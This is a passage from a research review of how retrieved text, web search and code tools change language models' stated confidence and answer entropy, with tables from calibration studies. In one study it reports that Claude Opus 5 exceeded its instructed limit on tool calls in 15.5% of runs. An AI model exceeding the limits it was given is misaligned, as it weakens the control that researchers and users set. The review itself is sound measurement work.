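Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that models take "false certainty" from extra text even when it is irrelevant, which would mean that they treat the amount of text as support. The rise in confidence after useless passages fits this explanation, but their test can't isolate the effect of text length because every extra passage was about as long as the correct one. Nobody varied the amount of text while holding the number and type of passages fixed.

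The best evidence that the amount of text affects confidence comes from an experiment without retrieval. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, took Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on maths problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and asked the model to rate its confidence. They then put text from Shakespeare's plays before the problem and asked again, with the reasoning unchanged. The model gave its highest confidence score to 62% of the solutions with no added text, 68% with 128 added tokens and 90.4% with 16,000.

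The model probably did not treat Shakespeare as support for an algebra answer. Rodionov and colleagues found that added text also made the model check its work less. When they let it continue from the same point, it finished reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait" and "maybe" less often with the added text. Less checking could raise the model's confidence even if it doesn't mistake the added text for evidence. The three short passages in the NOVA experiments are much closer in length to 128 tokens than to 16,000, so this effect is probably small there and larger in an agent that has read twenty web pages.

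Other results count against the volume of retrieved text as a general explanation. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, evidence for another question lowered confidence in five of the six combinations of model and question set. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that unrelated documents rarely raised confidence on medical questions, although it measured output probabilities. In the NOVA data, Llama's average ECE was 0.27 with irrelevant passages and no correct one, about half its figure with no passages. The two numbers come from separate tests, but if volume alone created confidence, the irrelevant passages should have made calibration worse.

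Much of the disagreement may come from whether the model also had a passage that answered the question. The controlled NOVA test paired useless text with such a passage, while Kim and colleagues gave the model only useless text. A passage that answers the question may look better next to two that don't. That contrast, not the amount of text, would raise confidence in the NOVA test but not in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

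### When the evidence is incomplete

Models' confidence seems to be more reliable when the evidence is plainly useless than when it is almost enough. When Kim and colleagues removed about half the sentences from the worked maths solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 20 points but its confidence fell by only 3. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% to 67%, yet it stated 96% confidence on average.

*I Don't Know* (2026) found something similar with a cruder measure, whether a system answered or said that it didn't know. A GPT-based system answered confidently on 22 of 30 questions when it had relevant passages and on 19 when the passages were incomplete. For a Mistral-based system, the count fell further, from 19 to 8. With irrelevant passages, both systems almost always said that they didn't know. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the results suggest that models differ in how confidently they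 answer from partial evidence.

An agent often has partial evidence, such as a page that confirms three of the five details in a question. This is progress, but the other two details may rule out the candidate answer.

### Passages that sound authoritative

Kim and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the evidence seemed while keeping the correct answer in it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, and when it was more detailed, but their accuracy fell in both cases. Confidence and accuracy both rose when the evidence was recent or experimental. Trusting a reputable source more is reasonable, but the models' confidence should not have risen when their answers were no better.

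The effect isn't universal. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels made no significant difference to three models' confidence when the models judged whether an argument contained a fallacy. But a fallacy is visible in the argument itself, so a reader needs the source much less than when checking a fact.

Newer models differ widely in how far they follow a source's claimed reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached a wrong answer to a source and told the model that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. When the claimed reliability increased from 20% to 90%, the rate at which a Gemma model adopted the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, and a Claude model's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 7% and 10%, and Qwen3-32B adopted the wrong answer about a quarter of the time at every level of claimed reliability. The experiment measured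 answers, not confidence, but it shows that results from one model family do not reliably predict results from another.

The tone of a passage may also carry over into the answer. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question and rated the tone of their wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). Wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher after three false passages than after passages from Wikipedia. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers in the Wikipedia condition must have been mostly hedged. The evidence is weak because the study used 100 questions and rated tone by hand instead of measuring a stated probability. Yigit-Sert also had a model write the false passages in a confident tone, which GPT-4o and Llama may simply have copied.

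### From one retrieval to an agent's search

Sources often conflict in real searches. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches return contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. But real conflicts often have visible causes, such as an outdated page or two people with the same name, and a careful reader can sometimes resolve them. Gemini wrote NOVA's false passages to be plausible, and the model had no date or publisher with which to judge them. NOVA also included two false passages for every true one, which is probably a higher proportion than most searches return, so the ECE of 0.49 is better read as a stress test result than as an estimate for ordinary use.

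The choice of models also limits what these experiments show about current agents. The models in the NOVA experiments have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-4o handled contradictions much better than the small models did, though in an easier test, so current agents may not be as bad as Llama 3.1 8B.

In all these retrieval experiments, the model also had to answer from the passages it was given, whereas an agent can search again. If its search results name three different planets, it can open the original episode guide and rule out two of them. It can also search for the planet it already favors and, if that planet is wrong, collect more pages that repeat the mistake.

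## Experiments that compare search tools with code tools

An agent that searches again gets more text, but nothing in the results marks its answer as right or wrong. An agent that runs a program with a bug, by contrast, often gets an error message. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "evidence tools", such as web search, which return information of uncertain relevance or truth, from "verification tools", such as a code interpreter, a calculator or a symbolic solver, which execute something and report the result or an error. In the paper's pilot study, search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident.

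### The pilot study

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, in three settings. In the direct setting, it answered from memory. In the prompted setting, it had a tool and instructions for using it, with no further training. In the trained setting, it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which has a model try many tasks and reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward.

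The search agents were trained with a published recipe called Search-R1 and answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The code agents could run Python and were trained with a similar recipe called SimpleTIR. They worked on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and on MATH-500, a larger and easier set of competition problems.

The main measure was the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, counting only questions it got wrong in all three settings. This makes the comparison fairer because a better agent gets the easier questions right, which leaves its mistakes on harder ones. Averaging over all mistakes would therefore compare the agents on different sets of questions.

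| Question set (tool) | Direct: accuracy | Direct: confidence when wrong | Prompted: accuracy | Prompted: confidence when wrong | Trained: accuracy | Trained: confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% | 0.879 | 34.3% | 0.901 | 43.1% | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 0.859 | 22.4% | 0.911 | 27.4% | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 0.968 | 4.4% | 0.915 | 18.2% | 0.868 |
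| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 0.968 | 5.8% | 0.904 | 19.8% | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 0.971 | 48.6% | 0.913 | 77.0% | 0.890 |

On Natural Questions, confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.901 with prompted search and 0.948 after training. On AIME 2024, it fell from 0.968 to 0.915 and then to 0.868. The other datasets show the same two patterns. Xuan and colleagues report that both the increases and the decreases between the no-tool and trained settings were statistically significant.

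Much of the increase in confidence in wrong answers with search came from training. Giving the model a search tool without training raised this confidence by 2 points on Natural Questions and 5 on HotpotQA, and training added another 5 or 6. With code, most of the decrease came before training, although the untrained model used the tool badly and got fewer problems right with it than without it.

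### Why code might lower confidence

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. An interpreter reports syntax errors, crashes and mismatched data types, so the agent gets some sign when its work has gone wrong. They acknowledge that this feedback is only partial, because a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. A search engine nearly always returns passages, relevant or not, and these can look like support because they often share words with the question. Xuan and colleagues also suggest that the model treats searching as due diligence, so searching raises its confidence whatever it finds.

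This is plausible, but the pilot doesn't test it directly. A direct test might compare runs that hit errors with runs that didn't, or use a search engine that sometimes returned nothing. The due-diligence argument doesn't obviously favour code either, since writing and running a program is at least as diligent as typing a query. Confidence also fell further after training. If error messages were what lowered it, one might expect some of it to come back, because a trained agent should write fewer broken programs.

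The pilot also changed the subject along with the tool: it paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics. The model's confidence in wrong answers started at 0.97 on the maths problems, so it could hardly have risen, but it started lower on the factual questions. Testing both tools with the same model on the same questions would be a cleaner comparison.

If error messages are what makes code tools protective, a code tool should offer much less protection when it returns a wrong number without an error. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 14 models on simple arithmetic problems. The experimenters let the agent's program run normally, then multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor of up to 2, sometimes also reversing the sign. In a parallel test, they rewrote web search results to support a plausible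 wrong answer. The agents gave the false answer 35.5% of the time with code and 68.0% with search.

Some of that difference could arise because the models are better at arithmetic than at trivia. But it persists among questions that a model could answer without tools, where the rates were 33.5% for code and 56.4% for search. Agents therefore resisted false code outputs somewhat better even without error messages, which suggests that these messages are not the whole explanation.

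The models still adopted the false numbers a third of the time, even though they could do the sums themselves. When Yang and colleagues presented the false numbers to six of the models as information from the user, adoption dropped from 40.2% to 1.8%. The two conditions also differed in the structure of the exchange, but the size of the drop fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give up more of their own belief for a tool than for a user. Two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs in which they went on to give the false answer. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the agents' confidence, so the experiment can't show whether noticing a conflict would have lowered the confidence they stated.

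In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about when a search agent's confidence forms. They asked the agent for a confidence score twice, once after the last search results arrived and again after it answered. In runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that ended in a wrong answer, they replaced the model's activations at a single token with the average from runs that ended in a right answer. Replacing them at the first confidence score raised the expected digit of the final score by up to 0.36, compared with at most 0.07 at the last token of the answer.

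So the final confidence seems to depend more on the model's assessment of the search results than on the answer it then wrote, as we would expect if reading the results creates the confidence. However, the model may also just be repeating a number it wrote earlier, and the experiment doesn't explain why that number was high.

### What happened to overall calibration

Calibration depends on accuracy as well as on confidence in wrong answers. On Natural Questions, search training raised the model's confidence in wrong answers by 7 points, but it raised accuracy by almost 28. If the model's confidence across all questions was close to its confidence in wrong answers, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.879 − 0.155 = 0.724 without tools and 0.948 − 0.431 = 0.517 with trained search. On this estimate, the agent with trained search was better calibrated overall, even though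 it was more confident in its mistakes.

Xuan and colleagues report the ECE of the trained agents elsewhere in the paper, which allows a check on the last column of estimates.

| Question set (tool) | Direct: estimated gap | Prompted: estimated gap | Trained: estimated gap | Trained: measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.528 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.699 |
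| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.692 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.151 |

The estimates are close to the measured values for the trained agents, but there is nothing to check them against for the other two settings. The confidence figure covers only questions that the model missed in all three settings. The model may have been more confident in its right answers, or less confident in answers to questions that only one version of it missed.

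This weakness probably doesn't change the conclusion on Natural Questions. The direct setting's gap would have been no larger than the trained agent's 0.528 only if its average confidence had been 0.683 or less. At most 57% of the questions can belong to the group missed in all three settings, because the trained agent got the rest right. If the group made up half of the questions, the model's average confidence on the other half would have had to be about 0.49, even though that half would include every question it got right and it averaged 0.88 on questions it got wrong.

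The gap probably grew on HotpotQA, but only by 2 or 3 points. That increase would disappear if average confidence in the direct setting were 0.89 instead of 0.86.

Trained code use seems to have reduced the gap on all three sets of problems, but prompting the untrained model to use code seems to have widened it on all three. The widening was clearest on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence in wrong answers fell by only 6. The trained code agent was still badly calibrated on hard problems. Its ECE on AIME was about as high as the trained search agent's on HotpotQA, and its AUROC on AIME 2024 was 0.489, no better than chance.

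### Near-constant confidence

In the same paper, Xuan and colleagues report results for three search agents on three question sets. These agents were baselines for a method that trains models to report calibrated confidence. They had only the ordinary Search-R1 training, which rewards right answers in the required format regardless of stated confidence. The sum of accuracy and ECE is surprisingly regular across these results.

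| Search agent | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.431 + 0.528 = 0.96 | 0.274 + 0.699 = 0.97 | 0.348 + 0.610 = 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 + 0.363 = 0.97 | 0.548 + 0.424 = 0.97 | 0.407 + 0.441 = 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.457 + 0.452 = 0.91 | 0.466 + 0.408 = 0.87 | 0.422 + 0.287 = 0.71 |

If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. (If it is underconfident in some groups, this sum is higher than its average confidence.) In five of the nine cases, then, the agent's average confidence was about 96% or 97%, while its accuracy ranged from 27% to 61%.

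The average could hide variation from one answer to the next, but the Brier scores suggest that there was little useful variation. An agent that gives every answer the same confidence c and has accuracy a gets a Brier score of

$$\text{BS} = (c - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

For the 3B agent on HotpotQA, the formula gives 0.699² + 0.274 × 0.726 = 0.688, and the actual score was 0.686. On Natural Questions, it gives 0.524, compared with an actual score of 0.519. The agent would have scored almost as well if it had reported 96% confidence in every answer.

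Xu and colleagues found the same thing with a separately trained agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on eight question sets. Its accuracy ranged from 10.6% on MuSiQue, where questions need several linked facts, to 62.5% on TriviaQA, but the sum of accuracy and ECE stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 on all eight. Before training, with the same search tool, the sum was between 0.74 and 0.82. Training therefore appears to have raised average confidence by about 12 points. Average accuracy rose by more, from 13.7% to 37.0%, so ECE fell from 0.633 to 0.518. AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.581 to 0.552.

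Because confidence is almost fixed, calibration error differs between question sets mostly because accuracy does. A search agent's accuracy depends heavily on whether the search finds the answer. Xuan and colleagues' 3B agent got 34.8% of SimpleQA Verified right when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its ECE was 0.610. When they connected it to a commercial web search service, it got 76.2% right. At that accuracy, its average overconfidence can't exceed 24 points, even if it reports complete certainty in every answer. Better search results would make this agent look far better calibrated even if it got no better at judging its own answers. Worse results would make it look worse calibrated in the same way, and a user who sees "96%" can't tell from that figure that the search has gone badly.

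Qwen3-4B's confidence did vary. Its average was much lower on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are unlike those in its training, and its AUROC there was 0.874. The confidence of the code agent in the pilot seems to have varied less. Its confidence in wrong answers was 0.87 on AIME 2024, where it solved 18% of the problems, and 0.89 on MATH-500, where it solved 77%. Using code may have lowered this model's default confidence without making it much more responsive to difficulty.

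*Wired for Overconfidence* offers a possible reason for such defaults. In the small models it examined, largely the same internal components inflated stated confidence across datasets, which would tend to produce similar confidence scores for easy and hard questions. But nobody has shown that these components also inflate confidence after a search.

In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B a set of tools and questions about obscure subjects. At each step, the model had to state its confidence in using the tool it had picked. In an early example of fixed confidence, the models tended to repeat one score for a given tool, such as 80% whenever they searched. For GPT-4, accuracy plus ECE came to 0.81 on two of the three question sets, which is about what a constant 80% would produce. Unlike in the later studies, the score was for the use of a tool rather than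 the final answer, but Shen and colleagues compared its average over the steps with whether the answer was right.

One of their results shows that a low calibration error can be misleading by itself. GPT-3.5 refused to answer most of the questions in PopQA and got 6.4% right. The program recorded zero confidence when a response contained no score, so the ECE was 0.010, which is nearly perfect.

In the remedy, also called SMARTCAL, one model first judges whether the question needs tools and which ones would help. The agent then answers the question, and another model adjusts its confidence using a table of how often answers at each confidence level were right on earlier questions. Average ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.207, and accuracy rose by 8.6 points. In a separate test on one question set, the table alone reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.245 to 0.126 and left its accuracy unchanged. Because the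 table only relabels confidence levels, it can bring a default of 80% closer to the average success rate but can't identify which answers deserve less confidence.

### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have repeated the pilot's comparison of direct, prompted and trained tool use on a larger model. Xuan and colleagues tested agents with up to 7 billion parameters and left open how the effect changes with scale. A few experiments on larger models are relevant to parts of that comparison, and they give less reason to expect a fixed confidence near 96%. For example, Li and colleagues found that a 122-billion-parameter Qwen agent's average confidence dropped from 77% halfway through its searches to 65% at the end.

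The closest comparison of tool sets comes from an experiment on how agents respond to each other's claims. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 53 factual questions under different conditions, with about 210 runs per condition. In some runs it had web search, page fetching and code, with instructions to make at most eight tool calls. In others it had only search and a limit of three calls. Some of the search-only runs began with a correct or wrong claim about the answer.

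| Condition | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search, page fetching and code | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Search only | 32.5% | 45.5% |
| Search only, after a correct claim | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Search only, after a wrong claim | 34.0% | 69.2% |

With search alone, Opus 5 was overconfident by 13 points on average. Xuan and colleagues' three small agents had calibration errors of 29 to 70 points when they searched Wikipedia. Opus 5's confidence fell by almost half when it lost the other tools, so its confidence evidently reflected search failures to some extent. But a wrong claim raised the model's confidence by 24 points with almost no change in accuracy. Opus 5 gave the claimed answer in 54.2% of the runs with a wrong claim.

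These figures can't separate the effect of code from that of fetching pages or making more calls. The choice of questions also exaggerates the contrast in accuracy. Liu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in preliminary runs with the full set of tools and whose answers did not appear on the first page of search results. The model exceeded its limit on tool calls in 15.5% of runs. That rate failed a check that Liu had registered in advance, so Liu treats the results as exploratory.

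*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared models with and without search on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Ten large models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, estimated the probabilities of events in 150 prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models made forecasts at five points between each market's opening and closing. The search tool returned only material from before the forecast date, and the models couldn't see the market price.

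Search improved the Brier scores of all ten models when Lee and colleagues pooled the five dates. This counts against the idea that search generally makes a model's probabilities worse. However, forecasting an event differs from stating confidence in an answer, and the Brier score rewards better information as well as better calibration. The gains were largest just before the markets closed, when news reports had probably answered many of the questions.

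Search made the forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and on political questions it made them worse for seven of the ten models. GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was almost equal to the market's without search and 48% higher with it. The score alone doesn't show whether the pages pointed GPT-5.2 towards the wrong outcomes or made its probabilities too extreme.

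## Answer probabilities with and without retrieved documents

The search experiments relied on the confidence that models stated. With an open model, researchers can instead measure the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers before and after a document is added to the prompt. This shows how the document changes the model's uncertainty, without any error the model makes in stating its confidence.

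### How a document changes the distribution

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x from memory, and p(y | x, c) the same probability with document c in the prompt. Both are products of token probabilities, and the document affects every factor of the second, so a different document can produce a different answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a question asking who sings a certain duet with Reba McEntire. Gemma 2 9B correctly answered Linda Davis when it had a passage about the song. It answered Ronnie Dunn when it instead had a passage about an album of McEntire's duets, and Trisha Yearwood when it had a different passage about the same album.

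To measure how far a document moves the distribution, one can fix the tokens of an answer and compare the two next-token distributions at each position t:

$$m_t = \sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x, c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t}, x, c)}{p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary, and y_{<t} stands for the answer's tokens before position t. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the document makes no difference. It is usually large at a name or date that comes from the document and small at a word like "the".

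Suppose a model has to name Manchester United's stadium, and treat each name as one token. From memory, the model gives the correct answer, Old Trafford, a probability of 60%, Wembley 30% and everything else 10%. One document changes these to 95% for Old Trafford, 3% for Wembley and 2% for the rest, a KL divergence of 0.48 bits from the original distribution. Another document changes them to 95% for Wembley, 3% for Old Trafford and 2% for the rest, a divergence of 1.40 bits. The second divergence is larger because that document overturned the model's first choice. Entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.33 bits in both cases, even though the second document leads the model to favor the wrong stadium.

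A model's entropy can fall while the model stays calibrated. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured models' uncertainty about the next tokens of books. It fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token as the preceding text grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, but the models' prediction loss stayed within 4% of what their own probabilities implied. The same may not hold for retrieved documents, because the earlier chapters of a book help to predict the next sentence, while a retrieved document may be irrelevant to the question.

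### Five axioms

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a model gets a document. In the stadium example, they come to this:

| Axiom | Answer from memory | Document | Answer with the document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Names Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
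| 2 | Wembley | Names Old Trafford | Wembley | Rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Names Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Names Old Trafford | Wembley | Rise |
| 5 | Old Trafford | Is about something else | Old Trafford | Stay about the same |

Axioms 1, 2 and 5 fit Bayes' theorem fairly well. A document that supports an answer should reduce doubt about it, one that contradicts the answer should increase doubt, and an irrelevant one has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave doubt unchanged.

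Soudani and colleagues derive axioms 3 and 4 from the premise that a wrong answer should always have higher uncertainty than a right one. This is a strict premise, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on some answers it gives with 90% confidence and right on some it gives with 60%. If the premise held for every pair of answers, AUROC would be 1. It is more reasonable as a requirement on averages, which is mainly how they tested it.

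All five axioms also assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself.

### Uncertainty on PopQA

Soudani and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on about 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. For each question, they drew ten answers and computed seven measures of uncertainty.

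Four of the measures use token probabilities. Predictive entropy is the average of −ln P over the sampled answers, where P is an answer's probability. Semantic entropy is similar but first groups answers that mean the same thing. The other two are versions of these that give extra weight to the tokens most important to the meaning. The remaining three measures compare the ten answers with each other without using probabilities. One of them, the sum of eigenvalues, is roughly the number of different meanings among the answers, from 1 if all ten agree to 10 if they have nothing in common.

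The models answered with no document, with a random one, with one from each of three retrieval systems, and with an ideal document for the question. The table gives the averages on PopQA for two of the seven measures.

| Document | Llama 2: predictive entropy | Llama 2: distinct meanings | Mistral: predictive entropy | Mistral: distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 4.25 | 1.51 | 4.18 |
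| Random | 1.11 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| BM25 | 0.54 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Contriever | 0.46 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| BM25 with reranking | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Ideal | 0.34 | 1.17 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

Llama 2's predictive entropy fell from 1.29 with no document to 0.34 with the ideal one. The geometric mean of the corresponding probabilities rose from about 28% to 71%. Entropy should fall when a document contains the answer, but it also fell to 1.11 with a random document that gave the model no useful information. Mistral's ten answers agreed with each other as closely after a random document as after the ideal one, with a score of 1.08 in both cases.

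Part of the fall may come from a difference in instructions. The prompt without a document told the model only to answer the question, while the prompt with a document told it to use at most ten tokens and to draw on either the document or its memory. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, and Kim and Kang found that changing the instructions alone can change token scores substantially. The instructions were the same for random and ideal documents, so comparing those two avoids this problem. Llama 2's entropy distinguishes the two kinds of document, but Mistral's agreement score doesn't.

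With random documents, Mistral's near-perfect agreement must have come from answers that changed, because where the answer stayed word for word the same, the average number of distinct meanings was 1.45. Its score therefore also doesn't mean that random documents made it sure of its original answers. Another agreement measure, which can't go below zero, averaged 0.03 over all questions but 0.36 over the unchanged answers, so at most about a tenth of the answers can have stayed the same. Some of the others may have differed only in wording.

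One possible explanation is that Mistral often replied that the document didn't contain the answer, since ten refusals agree with each other perfectly. Soudani and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it is common in newer models. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B random documents with TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly from memory, and it declined to answer 97.6% of them. The base model, which has no assistant training, still answered 89.4% correctly when given random documents with the questions it had known from memory. Refusing may be a reasonable response to a useless document, but a program that uses agreement to measure confidence would rate the refusal as a very reliable answer.

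### Which axioms fail

The next table shows Llama 2's uncertainty on PopQA without a document and then with one. The documents came from Contriever for axioms 1 to 4 and were random for axiom 5.

| Axiom | What happened to the answer | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right both times | Fall | 0.74 → 0.41 | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| 2 | Same wrong answer | Rise | 0.82 → 0.59 | 2.09 → 1.27 |
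| 3 | Wrong, then right | Fall | 1.42 → 0.30 | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| 4 | Right, then wrong | Rise | 1.01 → 0.56 | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| 5 | Unchanged, random document | Stay the same | 0.90 → 0.91 | 2.27 → 2.22 |

Axioms 1 and 3 held, but axioms 2 and 4 failed because uncertainty fell when it should have risen. For those two axioms, the falls in the number of distinct meanings were statistically significant, but the falls in predictive entropy were not. The failure of axiom 4 is more worrying because a user would see the model become more certain just as it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Predictive entropy rose after only 38% of these switches, and the number of distinct meanings rose after 21%. Even when Llama 2 had the ideal document and still switched to a wrong answer, the number of distinct meanings fell from 3.57 to 1.45.

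The pattern has exceptions. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose when answers switched from right to wrong, as axiom 4 requires, from 0.89 to 1.36 for Llama 2 and from 0.83 to 1.14 for Mistral. On Natural Questions, Llama 2's predictive entropy barely changed after these switches. The number of distinct meanings didn't rise on average after them on any of the three question sets, so measures of agreement seem more prone to this failure than token probabilities.

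Soudani and colleagues sorted the cases by comparing the model's answers with the correct answer, without checking what Contriever's document contained. Some switches from right to wrong may therefore have followed a misleading document, which would break the assumption that documents are true. In another version of the test, they used a classifier to judge whether the document contradicted the answer, and axioms 2 and 4 again mostly failed. However, that version counted irrelevant documents as supporting the answer.

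Scores that fail the axioms can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After Llama 2 read a document, its wrong answers still had higher predictive entropy than its right ones (0.56 against 0.30 where the answer had changed, and 0.59 against 0.41 where it hadn't). The axioms compare scores with and without a document, while AUROC compares the scores of right and wrong answers given under the same condition.

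With Contriever's documents, AUROC for four of the measures ranged from 0.62 to 0.73 for Llama 2. Soudani and colleagues report that AUROC was often lower with documents than without, except when the model had the ideal document, so retrieval can also make the measures worse at ranking answers. They use the axioms to derive a correction that improves the ranking. The fall in the scores themselves matters most for a program that applies the same cut-off with and without documents, or that treats a fall in entropy after a search as a sign of success.

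### When an irrelevant document raises uncertainty

Adding a random document often raised a model's uncertainty even when its answer stayed the same, so not all extra text makes a model more certain. Where Llama 2's answer did not change, its predictive entropy rose from 2.07 to 2.25 on Natural Questions, from 0.87 to 1.16 on TriviaQA, and very slightly on PopQA. Mistral's entropy rose on TriviaQA but fell from 2.23 to 1.78 on Natural Questions.

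On PopQA, random documents lowered Llama 2's average entropy over all questions but not over those where its answer stayed the same, so the drop must have come from questions where the answer changed. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of text makes a model more confident in its existing answer. More likely, the document leads the model to a different reply, perhaps a refusal or a name from the page, and this reply varies less from sample to sample.

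On TriviaQA, adding a random document raised Llama 2's average predictive entropy over all questions from 1.14 to 1.42. Soudani and colleagues' conclusion that adding any document lowers uncertainty is therefore too strong for this measure.

### When the document is false

Assuming that documents are true simplifies the axioms, but the assumption is doubtful for web search. When a page wrongly gives Wembley as the answer, entropy can be used to detect the error only if the model has some doubt about the page.

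Recent models often accept a false statement that appears on its own. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

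These rates may be high because a statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where the expected answer comes from the statement whether or not it is true. When the prompt told five models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The experiment recorded answers but not probabilities, so it can't show whether the models' uncertainty rose.

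Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, point out that the final answer alone doesn't reveal whether a model followed the document or its memory. Comparing the answer's probability without the document, p(y | x), to its probability with the document, p(y | x, c), could help show which it followed, but they couldn't read the token probabilities of the commercial models they used. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly when the context asserted a popular misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis.

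### How models weigh documents against memory

Models give some weight to what they already know. In Jeripity Venkata's test with prior answers, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects, compared with 53.8% for popular ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and follow documents when their internal confidence is low.

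Entropy may not measure the relevant kind of confidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a study that used semantic entropy to measure uncertainty in a model's memory, and a separate score to measure how far a document shifted its outputs. Jeripity Venkata reports a correlation of 0.003 between semantic entropy and resistance to the document. Low entropy before a search may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model will keep a correct answer when it reads a false page.

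Interpretability research, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal parts, has found some mechanisms that raise entropy and others that lower it. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, copy earlier text. If "Trafford" followed "Old" in a document, these induction heads make "Trafford" more likely to follow "Old" in the answer. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disabled the five strongest induction heads in several small models. Right answers became less probable and entropy rose, so copying from a document normally lowers entropy.

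But the same heads also appear to activate "entropy neurons" in the last layer, a link that *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found in GPT-2 Small. These neurons flatten the probabilities and barely change the order of the candidate tokens. When Kuleshova and colleagues disabled them, entropy fell. The neurons therefore offset part of the certainty gained by copying, so a right answer taken straight from a document can still look uncertain. When Qwen3-8B answered conversational questions with its induction heads active, only 8.1% of the answers flagged as unsupported based on entropy were actually unsupported.

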